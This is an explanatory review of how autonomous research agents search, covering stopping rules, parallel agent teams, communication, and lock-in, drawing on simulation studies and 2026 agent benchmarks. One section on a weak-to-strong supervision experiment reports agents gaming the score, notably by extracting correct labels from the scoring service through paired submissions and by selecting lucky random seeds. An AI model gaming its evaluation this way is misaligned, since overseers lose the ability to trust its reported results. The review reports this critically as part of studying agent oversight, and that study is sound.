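A research agent that saves its best design isn't eliminated for trying a bad one, but it can run out of experiments. The simulations therefore suggest letting the working design fall further below the best one early in a long run, and tightening that limit as the remaining experiments run down. This is an inference from simulated firms that could see the exact value of every neighbouring design before moving, whereas a research agent has to run an experiment to get even one noisy reading.

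### People leave too early

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, observed how people handle the same decisions in a laboratory. Participants looked for good combinations of choices in tasks of varying complexity, built on the NK model. They searched close to their current combination after a success, but gradually tried more distant ones after failures. Complexity affected how far they searched only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded.

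Searching farther after a failure is roughly the reverse of what Kauffman and colleagues recommend for someone who is high on a slope but has not reached the top. That person will meet many failures, and each one encourages a longer jump when long jumps are least likely to work. Billinger and colleagues found that participants explored too much because they gave up on local improvements too early.

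Suppose a configuration has ten neighbours and exactly one is better. Someone who tests three different neighbours will miss the better one 70% of the time, so three failures in a row are weak evidence that no neighbour is better. Someone who tests seven will still miss it 30% of the time.

Language models may need the opposite correction. Several of the models that Karim and Keon tested tried too few new candidates, and the three in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* searched greedily. An overseer who expects an agent to give up as readily as a person may give it instructions that make it explore even less.

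### FML-bench

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about research agents by comparing six of them on 18 machine-learning problems, such as making a classifier fairer or stopping a network from forgetting earlier tasks. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so the comparison isolates the search strategy. Each agent made three runs of 100 experiments per problem, for 324 runs in total. Agents saw only validation scores, and a separate test at the end measured their improvement over the starting code. Improvement is usually given as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, so a gain of 0.05 would be five percentage points of accuracy.

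Zou and colleagues also divided the problems into two halves, which they call opportunity-dense and opportunity-sparse. After seeing the results, they built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch. The averages for each half, calculated from their results for each problem, are:

| Agent | How it searches | All 18 | Dense 9 | Sparse 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy at first, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
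| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with notes | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keeps only improvements | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Tree search: improves the best or repairs failures | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Pursues separate ideas, one after another | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
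| AIRA | Tree search that also favours less-tried branches | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Autoresearch, a version of Karpathy's loop, almost matched the much more elaborate AI Scientist v2 overall. It came first on the dense problems and sixth of seven on the sparse ones. Zou and colleagues explain that a greedy agent does well when small changes often help but stalls when most changes fail, because it discards any change that isn't an immediate improvement.

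That explanation fits the theory, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. The density measure uses only the experiments that beat the starting code, and divides the size of their gains by how far the code had moved. It therefore reflects how large the gains were more than how often changes succeeded. It also comes from the same runs it is meant to explain. One sparse problem, recognizing coloured digits when the colours mislead, accounts for much of the difference between the AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch on the sparse problems. Without it, the AI Scientist v2 averages 0.045 and Autoresearch 0.031. Autoresearch still had the best result of the original six agents on two of the nine.

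AdaptiveSearch begins as a copy of Autoresearch. From experiment 51 onwards, it checks how much its best validation score has risen over the last 50 experiments. If the rise is 0.025 or less, it switches permanently to a broader search. On an accuracy task, an agent that has gained two percentage points in 50 experiments will still switch. If more than 30 experiments remain, it starts three branches from its best designs so far and works on them in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, not just different settings. Within a branch, the agent again keeps only improvements.

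Almost all of AdaptiveSearch's advantage over Autoresearch came from the sparse problems, and it did only slightly worse on the dense ones. Its overall lead over the AI Scientist v2 is small given only three runs per problem, and Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch for the same 18 problems on which they tested it. Its broader phase also used a measure of how far agents had moved on each problem in the earlier runs, which an overseer wouldn't have for a new problem, but the overseer could still get the switching signal from the agent's log alone.

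#### Twelve measures of behaviour

To see what else predicted success, Zou and colleagues calculated 12 measures for each run. Four describe exploration: how widely the designs spread, how far the agent got from the starting code, how many distinct families of designs it tried, and how many directions it moved in. Four describe the timing of gains, two describe cost, and the remaining two are the share of valid experiments and the gap between validation and test results.

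The best score, averaged over the whole run, had the strongest correlation with final improvement (0.78). Part of this correlation is built in, because a run that ends high will usually have a high average. Agents that moved further from the starting code, and in fewer directions, did slightly better, but these correlations were only 0.12 and −0.14, and neither was statistically significant within the dense or the sparse half alone. The number of design families, the number of tokens (pieces of text the model processed) and the running time showed no clear relationship with final improvement.

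An earlier version of FML-bench from February 2026, with eight problems, found that agents performed better when their designs were more spread out. In the larger study, the same measure had a correlation of only 0.09 with performance, which could be chance. Variety alone is therefore a poor reason to let an agent continue.

The timing of the first success is more useful, but a slow start is a bad sign only on problems where early gains are normal. On the dense half, agents that improved on the starting code sooner tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.44 between the step of the first improvement and the final result). On the sparse half, the correlation was 0.02, and runs that made more of their progress in the second half of the budget tended to do better.

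How long an agent should persist also depends on the language model. When Zou and colleagues ran Autoresearch with three different models, Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best designs earliest, GPT-5.4 made many of its gains late, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final results. A limit on failed experiments that suits Claude Opus 4.6 could stop GPT-5.4 too soon.

### A stopping rule in numbers

Fifty experiments was a choice that Zou and colleagues made for runs of 100. An overseer can calculate a limit for a particular project by comparing what the agent can expect from continuing with what it can expect from its best alternative. Some systems restart on a fixed schedule instead, which ignores both. Here is an invented example:

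1. The log suggests that after a confirmed improvement there is a 90% chance that the current direction has more to give.
2. While it does, 5% of experiments produce an improvement, worth 0.4 points on average. That is 0.02 points per experiment.
3. The best alternative needs 20 experiments before the agent can judge it fairly. It has a 15% chance of raising the best score by one point, so it is worth 0.15/20 = 0.0075 points per experiment.
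4. Continuing is better as long as the chance that the current direction is still productive exceeds 0.0075/0.02 = 37.5%.

Each failure lowers that chance. After m failures in a row it is

9 × 0.95^m / (9 × 0.95^m + 1),

where 9 represents the initial odds of nine to one. The chance falls to 76% after 20 failures, 54% after 40 and 37% after 53. The agent should therefore switch after 53 consecutive failures, or about four and a half hours at Karpathy's pace. A confirmed improvement resets the count.

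The limit changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Failures before switching |
|---|---|
| As above | 53 |
| Improvements in 3% of experiments | 56 |
| Improvements in 10% of experiments | 35 |
| Alternative worth half as much | 72 |
| Alternative worth twice as much | 22 |

The right limit depends heavily on the value of the alternative, so it's worth asking the agent to name and justify its next idea before setting one. A 15% chance of success assumes the agent knows something about the new direction. After 100 blind jumps, the chance that 20 more will produce any new best is 17%, and the gain may be tiny.

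The rule slightly undervalues persistence, because a success would make further successes in the same direction more likely. If every apparent improvement resets the count, noise can keep an unproductive direction going indefinitely, so only improvements that survive a repeat measurement should reset it. With fewer than 20 experiments left, the agent can't give the alternative a fair trial, so it should spend the rest of the budget refining and checking its best design.

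## Running several agents without making them alike

A stopping rule determines when one agent tries its best alternative. An overseer with more compute can have several agents try different alternatives at once, then keep the best design any of them finds. How much this helps depends on how different the searches are.

Suppose one run has a 0.3 chance of finding the best region of a landscape. Four independent runs all miss it with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so at least one finds it with probability 0.76. With nine independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.96. Nine identical runs make the same choices and end in the same place, so their chance stays at 0.3.

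Most teams fall between full duplication and full independence. If there is a 50% chance that nine agents all pursue the same idea and a 50% chance that they search independently, the team finds the best region with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.63. Three fully independent agents would do slightly better, at 0.66.

Different starting code doesn't guarantee independence, because agents built on the same language model share its blind spots. A success rate of 0.3 could mean that the agent always succeeds on three problems in ten and never on the other seven, in which case extra runs add nothing. If past runs on any given problem usually all succeeded or all failed, they were far from independent.

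Deliberately different searches can even beat independent ones. Suppose ten regions are equally likely to contain the best design, and each agent has time to search one. If nine agents pick regions at random, at least one will search the right region only 61% of the time, because some will pick the same region. If the overseer assigns them nine different regions, one will search the right region 90% of the time.

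### Fast and slow communication

Agents working in parallel can share results to avoid repeating each other's failures, but they become alike if they copy each other's designs. In the three-choice landscape, suppose one agent is at 100 (0.60) and another has just reached 011 (0.58). If the second agent copies the first immediately, both are stuck at 0.60. If it instead makes one more move of its own, it reaches 111 (0.80), and the first agent can then copy that design.

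*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated this trade-off on larger NK landscapes. Each agent searched locally and periodically copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own. Frequent copying improved results early on but worsened them in the long run. Groups with few connections, where good solutions spread slowly, also ended up with better solutions than well-connected groups.

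Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on whether well-connected groups search better. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional landscape, and well-connected groups did better. But in the data-science competitions reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, poorly connected groups did better every time, on both their best and average solutions.

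### Partial isolation

An overseer can allow agents partial contact with one another. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) simulates organizations made up of small groups. The final version was published in 2010 as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*. The model extends March's model of shared beliefs, not the NK model. In the 2006 version, each person holds 100 beliefs in blocks of five, and a block scores only if all five are correct. People gradually adopt the majority view among those of their contacts who are doing better than they are.

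Long-run results were best when about 10% of links ran between groups. With more cross-links, everyone's beliefs converged sooner and on a worse set. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average score was about 37 out of 100. Completely isolated groups scored close to zero.

That last result is weak evidence about research agents. People in the model never test anything themselves, so an isolated group can only recombine the beliefs its members started with. A research agent runs its own experiments and can make progress alone, so isolation should hinder it much less.

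Contact can also be partial in time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave groups of three people a travelling salesman problem with 25 cities and 17 rounds in which to improve their routes. Some participants saw their partners' routes every round, some every third round and some never. In a second set of trials, participants could also reload their own best route with one click:

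| Partners' routes visible | Groups that found the best route | Different routes tried per group | Found the best route, with reloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Intermittent contact combined the advantages of the other two arrangements. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as those without contact (48.3% versus 44.1%, a difference that could be chance), and their average route was as good as with constant contact. Even group leaders improved most in rounds with contact, even though they had no better route to copy. After two rounds apart, their partners' routes were more varied, and some contained good sections that the leader's route lacked.

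The reloading trials matter most for research agents because Karpathy's agent does something similar, automatically returning to its best design after every failed experiment. Reloading reduced the number of different routes by 20 to 29%, and the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. If agents behave like these participants, occasional contact will help a team of agents like Karpathy's only when something else keeps them exploring between exchanges.

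### Why the studies disagree

Whether agents do better with fewer connections depends partly on the landscape. Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016), in *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, simulated groups of 100 agents on 15 landscapes, including the types used by Lazer and Friedman and by Mason and Watts. They compared fully connected groups with sparse groups, in which each agent had four contacts. On NK landscapes and some others, the sparse groups reached higher final scores. On Mason and Watts's landscape, the fully connected groups led at first, but the sparse groups later caught up.

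Mason and Watts's landscape has about 1,090 peaks on average, and the NK landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5 have about 1,140, yet the two networks ranked in opposite order on the two kinds of landscape. So an estimate of the number of peaks isn't enough for an overseer to decide how much agents should share.

Long jumps made a larger difference than the network's structure. Groups did much better overall when a fifth of the agents' own trials were random long jumps, because the jumps produced new solutions for others to copy. The advantage of sparse groups was clearest without these jumps. Isolation helps partly by preserving variety, so a group that keeps generating variety needs less isolation.

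How agents use what they see also matters. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members follow the most common solution, and sparse groups do better when members copy the best one. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying from collaboration, in which agents combine their different perspectives to find solutions they otherwise couldn't. In its simulations, sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense ones did better when agents mostly collaborated. Simulated groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of individuals working alone.

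Some studies measure the group's average solution, while others measure its best one. Copying raises the average by improving the weakest members' solutions. That matters to a company whose employees all have to perform well, but an overseer who will keep only one design gains little from it. This is a reason to share less among research agents than among employees. It also suggests letting agents read each other's findings, including failures, while discouraging them from adopting each other's complete designs.

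### Consulting the same AI

Agents can become alike without communicating if they all get their ideas from the same place. O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated this in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, using 100 scientists on an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 5. In each round, a scientist has a 25% chance of copying a better solution from a contact, and otherwise changes one choice at random. Some scientists can ask an AI instead. The AI always suggests settings for the same four choices, and the scientist accepts the suggestion only if it helps.

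A shared AI takes the four settings from one of the most successful scientists. A personalized AI tests all 16 combinations and returns the one that works best with the rest of the asker's solution. O'Brien and colleagues varied how often scientists asked and what asking replaced. If it replaced copying, the AI worked like a literature search. If it replaced the scientist's own experiments, it worked like a data analyst. Scientists consulted it on either 25% or 75% of the relevant occasions:

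| What asking replaces | AI on 25% of occasions | AI on 75% of occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a colleague | Best: personalized AI for everyone | Best: personalized AI for half the scientists |
| Own experiments | Best: personalized AI for everyone, by a small margin | Best: personalized AI for half the scientists |

The shared AI did badly in the long run. When it replaced copying, it matched the personalized AI at first, but the community soon settled on a poor solution. When it replaced experiments, it gave the worst results at either rate. Solutions also became alike faster than in a community without AI.

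Personalization solved only part of the problem. Early suggestions brought large gains and later ones almost none, but scientists still gave up a chance to copy or experiment each time they asked. At the higher rate, when asking replaced experiments, a community where everyone had the personalized AI did worse than one with no AI. When only half the scientists had it, that half made rapid early progress, while the other half kept experimenting and supplied improvements later.

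Consulting the personalized AI more often did help when K was 10. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because neighbouring solutions then have less in common, so testing 16 combinations stays useful for longer. The best rate of consultation therefore depends on the landscape. Letting the AI change more than four choices made little difference. A safer lesson to carry over is that consulting the AI has a drawback even when the scientist rejects its advice.

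Several research agents built on one language model are in a similar position to scientists who all consult the shared AI. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, measured how much such agents repeat each other. They had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from an archive of papers published up to 2025. One measure, idea diversity, is high when similar proposals have little in common in their problem, motivation, approach and plan. These are the scores for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on the subject of automated research:

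| Source of the ideas | Idea diversity |
|---|---|
| Agents free to choose a topic | 18% |
| Agents with assigned topics | 59% |
| Agents with assigned topics that could also read earlier proposals | 64% |
| Papers by human researchers in 2026 | 88% |

Assigned topics made a large difference to how varied the ideas were, and reading other agents' proposals did not make the ideas more alike. But expert reviewers, who didn't know which documents came from AI, gave the lowest expected chance of success to proposals that resembled no human paper. Making the population up to 17 times larger brought the agents' ideas only slightly closer to those that human researchers went on to pursue. Zhong and colleagues did not have agents carry out the proposals, so the study can't show which ones would have worked.

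### Nine agents on an alignment problem

A 2026 experiment at Anthropic tested assigning directions to agents that did run their ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

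The score was the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is 60% accurate and the student would reach 80% when trained on correct labels, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered 0.5 of the gap. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the student about four billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

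Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment. It chose its own experiments, trained models and submitted predictions to a remote service, which held the correct labels and returned a score. Agents could post findings to a shared forum and download each other's code. Each agent in one team started with a different, loosely described research direction, while agents in the other team received none.

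The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. It recovered 0.97 of the gap within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model access, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap.

The comparison with people is limited because the researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked to the test that produced the final score, so the 0.97 is probably partly luck from picking the highest of many scores. Each condition had only one team, so chance may explain some of the advantage of assigned directions.

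#### How the ideas narrowed

To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families, such as data filtering or changes to the loss function. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the ideas in progress at each moment:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of active agents working on a given family. If nine agents work on nine families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If six work on one family and the other three on one each, it is 1.45 bits, and if all nine work on the same family, it is zero.

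Without assigned directions, entropy fell quickly as agents converged on a few families of ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Assigned directions prevented this collapse. Communication was probably not the only cause, because a large pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance also leaned heavily towards self-training. Further sampling and debate among models reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

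Those specific ideas also led to much worse results than the loose directions. Many sounded well founded but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted compute they could otherwise have redirected after the first bad signs. An overseer who assigns directions should therefore say where to look and leave the choice of experiments to the agent.

#### Looser workflows

The same was true of procedure. In development trials, agents did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of steps (proposing an idea, planning, running a quick test, then full training) than when they had no prescribed workflow. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents without a prescribed workflow first ran a small experiment to check it, while the fixed sequence pushed agents into full training anyway.

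Wen and colleagues also compared three ways of sharing findings. Copying all findings into every agent's own environment worked better than a keyword search or a remote search tool, because agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to look for.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for slow communication, because these agents could combine a finding with their own work instead of copying a whole design. That is closer to the collaboration that favours dense networks in *Copy or collaborate?* All three versions involved sharing, so the comparison can't show whether isolated agents would have done better. Wen and colleagues describe these workflow results as preliminary and did not confirm them at full scale.

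#### Exploits and transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On a mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.
- On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked, and so needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student.
- They extracted correct labels from the scoring service. An agent could submit the same predictions twice with one answer switched, and the higher score would reveal the right answer. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
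- In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many different random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

Limiting submissions stopped these exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. When agents share findings, one agent's exploit can spread to the rest of the team, so several agents reporting the same improvement do not independently confirm it.

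Honest improvements did not always transfer either. Wen and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the strong model's initial guesses, which the method relied on, were much weaker.

They also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The idea had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap, but here the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely, but also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them.

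A varied team offers some protection here because it leaves several candidates to test. Wen and colleagues describe four other ideas that used quite different methods and recovered between 0.62 and 0.93 of the gap. An overseer could test the best idea from each direction on new data, rather than several versions of the overall winner that may all fail for the same reason.

### Which runs to end early

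Running nine agents to the end is expensive, so an overseer may want to stop the weakest ones early. In *Myopia of Selection* (2007), Levinthal and Posen examined how often such selection removes the wrong searches. They simulated populations of 200 firms on NK landscapes for 100 periods. Each firm had 20 choices to make, divided into two linked halves, such as research and marketing. A firm's chance of elimination in each period depended on how far its performance was below the leader's.

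Without elimination, all the search methods they tried ended with nearly the same average performance. But early performance was a poor guide to which firms would finish high, and some methods made it worse than others. The last column gives the share of survivors that did not belong among the best firms at the end, when selection removed about 95% of the population:

| Search method | Correlation between performance in period 15 and at the end | Wrong survivors |
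|---|---|---|
| Adopt only changes that improve overall performance | 0.52 | 65% |
| Try changes blindly and reverse the failures | 0.36 | 71% |
| Work on one half first and start the other in period 30 | 0.27 | 77% |

Selection was still much better than chance, since eliminating 95% of firms at random would produce about 95% wrong survivors. For two runs, if scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the early leader also finishes ahead is

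1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between early and final scores. That is 67% for the first method in the table and 59% for the last.

The last method did worst because early progress on one half was a poor guide to the final result. When these firms started changing the other half, much of what they had learned about the first no longer applied. Research agents may have the same problem if one settles the data processing before working on the model and another does the reverse. Their early scores then reflect the order of work as much as the quality of the direction, so the overseer should wait until both have covered the main parts of the design before comparing them.

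A single cull in period 15 produced more errors than continuous selection, by 7 to 15% under strong selection and 17 to 33% under weak selection. Selecting on performance over the previous 20 periods instead of current performance also increased errors for all the methods that screened changes before adopting them. A firm that is climbing has left its old position, so its past performance is a weaker guide to where it will end up. For agents that keep only improvements, this suggests comparing their current best designs instead of their average scores over the run. But selection in Levinthal and Posen's model used exact performance values, so an overseer with noisy scores should remeasure those designs before comparing them.

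These results favour ending runs gradually and keeping some variety among the remaining runs. Little is lost by stopping one of two agents that are refining nearly the same design, but if an agent is the only one in its region, stopping it gives up the chance to learn what that region contains, even if that agent currently has the lowest score. Forking the leading run into several copies would use the freed compute, but would add less variety than starting a new run elsewhere.

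## Recognising premature convergence and lock-in

An agent's current rank alone doesn't show whether it is worth keeping, because even the leader may have stopped searching usefully. Premature convergence means narrowing to one region before sampling better ones. It usually comes from too little early evidence, such as one lucky reading. Lock-in means staying in a region because past investment, habit or rules make leaving unlikely, and it usually results from success. A run can have either problem without the other. For example, an agent that gives ten kinds of model a fair trial, picks the best and keeps tuning it long after the gains have stopped is locked in but did not converge prematurely.

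*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that may show both premature convergence and lock-in. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had 50 experiments to forecast traffic at 862 freeway sensors. After about ten, the temporal fusion transformer (TFT) had a typical error of about 0.0226, compared with 0.0227 for the next best type of model. The agent called TFT "the clear winner" in its notes, and from experiment 15 it worked almost entirely on refining TFT. In fourteen experiments, it tried to correct the model's forecasts after they were produced, without meaningful improvement. It never tried iTransformer, the model type that worked best for GPT-5.2 on the same task.

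It is unclear whether this did any harm. In the main results, TFT had a lower error than iTransformer (0.0214 against 0.0220), but in an appendix iTransformer reaches 0.0184 with an extra calibration step.

Searching widely can fail too. On a language-model training task, two GPT-5.2 runs never settled on a productive kind of design and finished at 1.006 and 1.011 bits per byte, while two others reached 0.964 and 0.970.

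### How success leads to lock-in

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a competency trap. An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it gains more experience with that procedure and never enough with a better one to make the better one worth using.

Suppose a familiar optimizer scores 70 untuned and can reach 75, while a new one scores 68 untuned and can reach 80. Each tuning experiment on either one closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its ceiling. At the start, the new optimizer needs two experiments to overtake the familiar one. After 20 experiments on the familiar optimizer, the new one is 6.4 points behind instead of 2, and needs eight experiments to overtake it. It never needs more than nine, so switching remains practical. But an agent that judges each idea by a single experiment will always reject the new optimizer.

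*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a similar process in markets. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so chance events can decide which one dominates. The winner isn't necessarily the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. In the optimizer example, suppose each optimizer's first reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the agent commits to the one that reads higher. About 24% of runs will choose the new optimizer and approach 80. The rest will approach 75, although the agent and the problem are the same.

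The adopters in Arthur's model are many separate buyers, whereas a research agent can easily restore an old version of its code. But the agent accumulates tuning that suits its current design, and a history in its prompt that favours similar designs.

*An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern like the competency trap in the writing of GPU kernels, small programs that run one calculation on a graphics processor. When a new approach beat the current best on its first attempt, the language model usually wrote dozens more kernels using it. The model wrote only a handful more for approaches that started behind, and often none for those that started far behind. The approach that human experts use appeared 18 times. It started slower than the current best in 16 of those cases, yet in 11 it later produced the fastest kernel of the run. These are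 associations, and some of the neglected approaches may not have been worth pursuing.

Models can turn an early success into a rule by writing it in their notes. In another task, models chose five nodes of a 217-node network to represent the whole. One model wrote "keep 143 fixed" in its saved notes, and another wrote notes that restricted the choice to eight nodes. Eight nodes allow only 56 combinations of five, compared with 3.8 billion for the full network.

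*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a feedback loop could narrow a search even without written rules. A language model proposes some kinds of edit more often than others, some kinds pass scoring more often, and accepted edits shape the next proposals. Suppose 50% of proposals adjust the training schedule, 30% the architecture and 20% the data, and the acceptance rates are 10%, 4% and 4%. Schedule edits will make up 71% of accepted changes. If later proposals copy those proportions, the share rises to 86%, even if the largest possible gains are in the architecture.

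### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows a single agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks and roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to design an image classifier that compares channels, the separate feature maps a network computes from an image. Most vision transformers compare parts of the image instead, so published recipes often didn't apply. Like Karpathy's agent, this one changed one thing at a time and kept only improvements, but it also logged its reasons.

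On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The very first change supplied 21.41 of those 26.92 points, or about 80%. It added feedforward layers, which ordinary transformers already have, so its share partly reflects a weak starting design. The first 42 experiments went like this:

| Experiments | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
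|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points (0.48 without the first change) |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

A falling acceptance rate doesn't prove that the agent was stuck, because improvements become rarer as any search reaches better solutions. Some of the late gains may not be real, since five of the last six were 0.13 points or less and not every accepted experiment was repeated. The other gain was 0.68 points and came after seven rejections in a row, so stopping the run after seven consecutive rejections would have missed it.

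Better evidence comes from what happened next. The last 12 of the 42 experiments failed. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers. It accepted 8 of the next 21 recorded changes and gained another 1.49 points, which shows that better designs had been available all along. The share of experiments that changed the code, and not just a setting, rose from 5% to 76%. But the researchers had also authorized code changes and rewritten the instructions at the same time, so nobody can say which of the three steps ended the plateau.

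The agent later moved to ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs, where it accepted only 2 of 17 recorded changes, for a total gain of 0.26 points. After the second accepted change, it tried five variations on it, all of which failed. During this stretch its log included the line "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", yet on the next turn it proposed another modification of the same kind. The sixth attempt was structurally different, but it crashed, and after a repair it scored below the current best. An overseer should therefore judge a change of direction by the edits that follow.

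The agent also kept outdated settings because they had worked before. Turning off Mixup and a related method, which blend training images together, had gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10. The agent kept them off when it moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, even though a mild form of Mixup gained 0.77 points there. It rechecked such settings only after the researchers told it to.

#### Workflow or model?

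A keep-or-discard loop is hill climbing, because it moves only to a better neighbour of the current design. It can't keep several designs at once, return to an earlier branch or combine two changes that help only when made together. Any agent that follows the loop will search greedily, whichever language model writes the proposals.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the narrowing to the workflow. They trace three habits mainly to it: always building on the current best design, never developing designs in parallel, and judging every result against a single champion. They trace two other habits to the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also kept returning to the same well-known papers. They attribute its preference for adjusting settings over changing structure equally to the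 workflow and the model.

This division is a judgement, since no run used a different workflow. The jump in code changes with the same model supports it, but the new instructions had asked for such changes. The caution after failures may also be partly sensible, because large changes to a good design usually make it worse.

#### Every recorded intervention

| When | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
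| Start | Set the question, design constraints, budgets and workflow |
| During the first CIFAR-10 phase | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking the queue |
| After experiment 42 | Gave access to papers and code repositories, required each idea to cite prior work or declare itself an extrapolation, and permitted code changes |
| Move to CIFAR-100 | Raised the limit on model size and told the agent to retune its training recipe |
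| During CIFAR-100 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas ahead of new settings |
| During CIFAR-100 | Required the agent to read its full log each session and introduced a summary written by the agent |
| Before ImageNet-1K | Required bold structural ideas and a novelty check for each, and supplied five example directions |
| Start of ImageNet-1K | Changed the benchmark, with separate protocols for screening and validation |
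| End | Stopped the project because progress had levelled off |

Safdar and Saadeldin call this record complete and emphasize that the agent chose every experiment. But the examples influenced its choices, since its ImageNet experiments included versions of all five. Some, such as sparse attention, were in the original brief, but the agent did not propose them until prompted. The appendix also mentions help missing from the record, including scripts that blocked training on the wrong machine and one or two hours of monitoring a day during active phases.

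This was one run of one agent on one problem. The researchers expect the broad pattern to recur elsewhere, but a different sequence of proposals could have led to a different design and a longer or shorter plateau.

### Narrowing beneath varied code

An agent can write very different code while repeating one idea. Ran and colleagues call the shared idea behind a family of designs a principle, and say that a search has reached a principle-level local optimum when it keeps producing new designs from a few principles that no longer change. To measure this, they label the best designs by principle and calculate the effective number of principles:

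exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is each principle's share of the designs. If 50 designs divide evenly between two principles, the effective number is 2. If 49 use one and a single design uses the other, it is 1.10.

They look for three things together: few principles, a large gap to a known better solution, and a plateau that begins with at least 30% of the budget left. The cutoffs depend on the task:

| Task | Measure of variety | Narrow if | Large gap if |
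|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Ways of organizing the calculation, in the 10 fastest kernels | At most 2 effective ways | At least twice as slow as an expert's kernel |
| Molecule design | Core structures, in the best 50 molecules | At most 3 effective structures | Score below 4.3, when the best known is 4.70 |
| Choosing network nodes | Nodes used in the best 50 sets | At most about 32 effective nodes | At least twice the reference error |

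Of 161 assessable runs, 55.3% met all three conditions. Another 23% had weaker support, such as a gap and a plateau without any sign of narrowing. In the main kernel experiments, 64 of 80 runs ended with at most two effective approaches and a kernel at least twice as slow as the expert's, and 48 of those 64 also plateaued early. For three of the four language models, the code still varied widely, with an average pairwise difference of 0.55 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

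The counts depend on the cutoffs. Adding an older model's runs gives 49 cases out of 82, which falls to 36 if the plateau must begin with half the budget left.

Diversity measures also depend on how attempts are labelled. In one run of PiEvo, a molecule optimizer, a single strategy of building large rings accounted for 90% of the last 1,000 attempts. Labelling the molecules by core structure hid this repetition. By that measure PiEvo looked healthy, ending with about 31 effective core structures on average.

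He and colleagues studied accepted edits in a version of Karpathy's loop, using Claude Opus 4.7 on four language-model tasks. They measured variety in four ways:

- how much the text of the last 20 accepted edits differs
- how many clusters the one-sentence descriptions of the edits form
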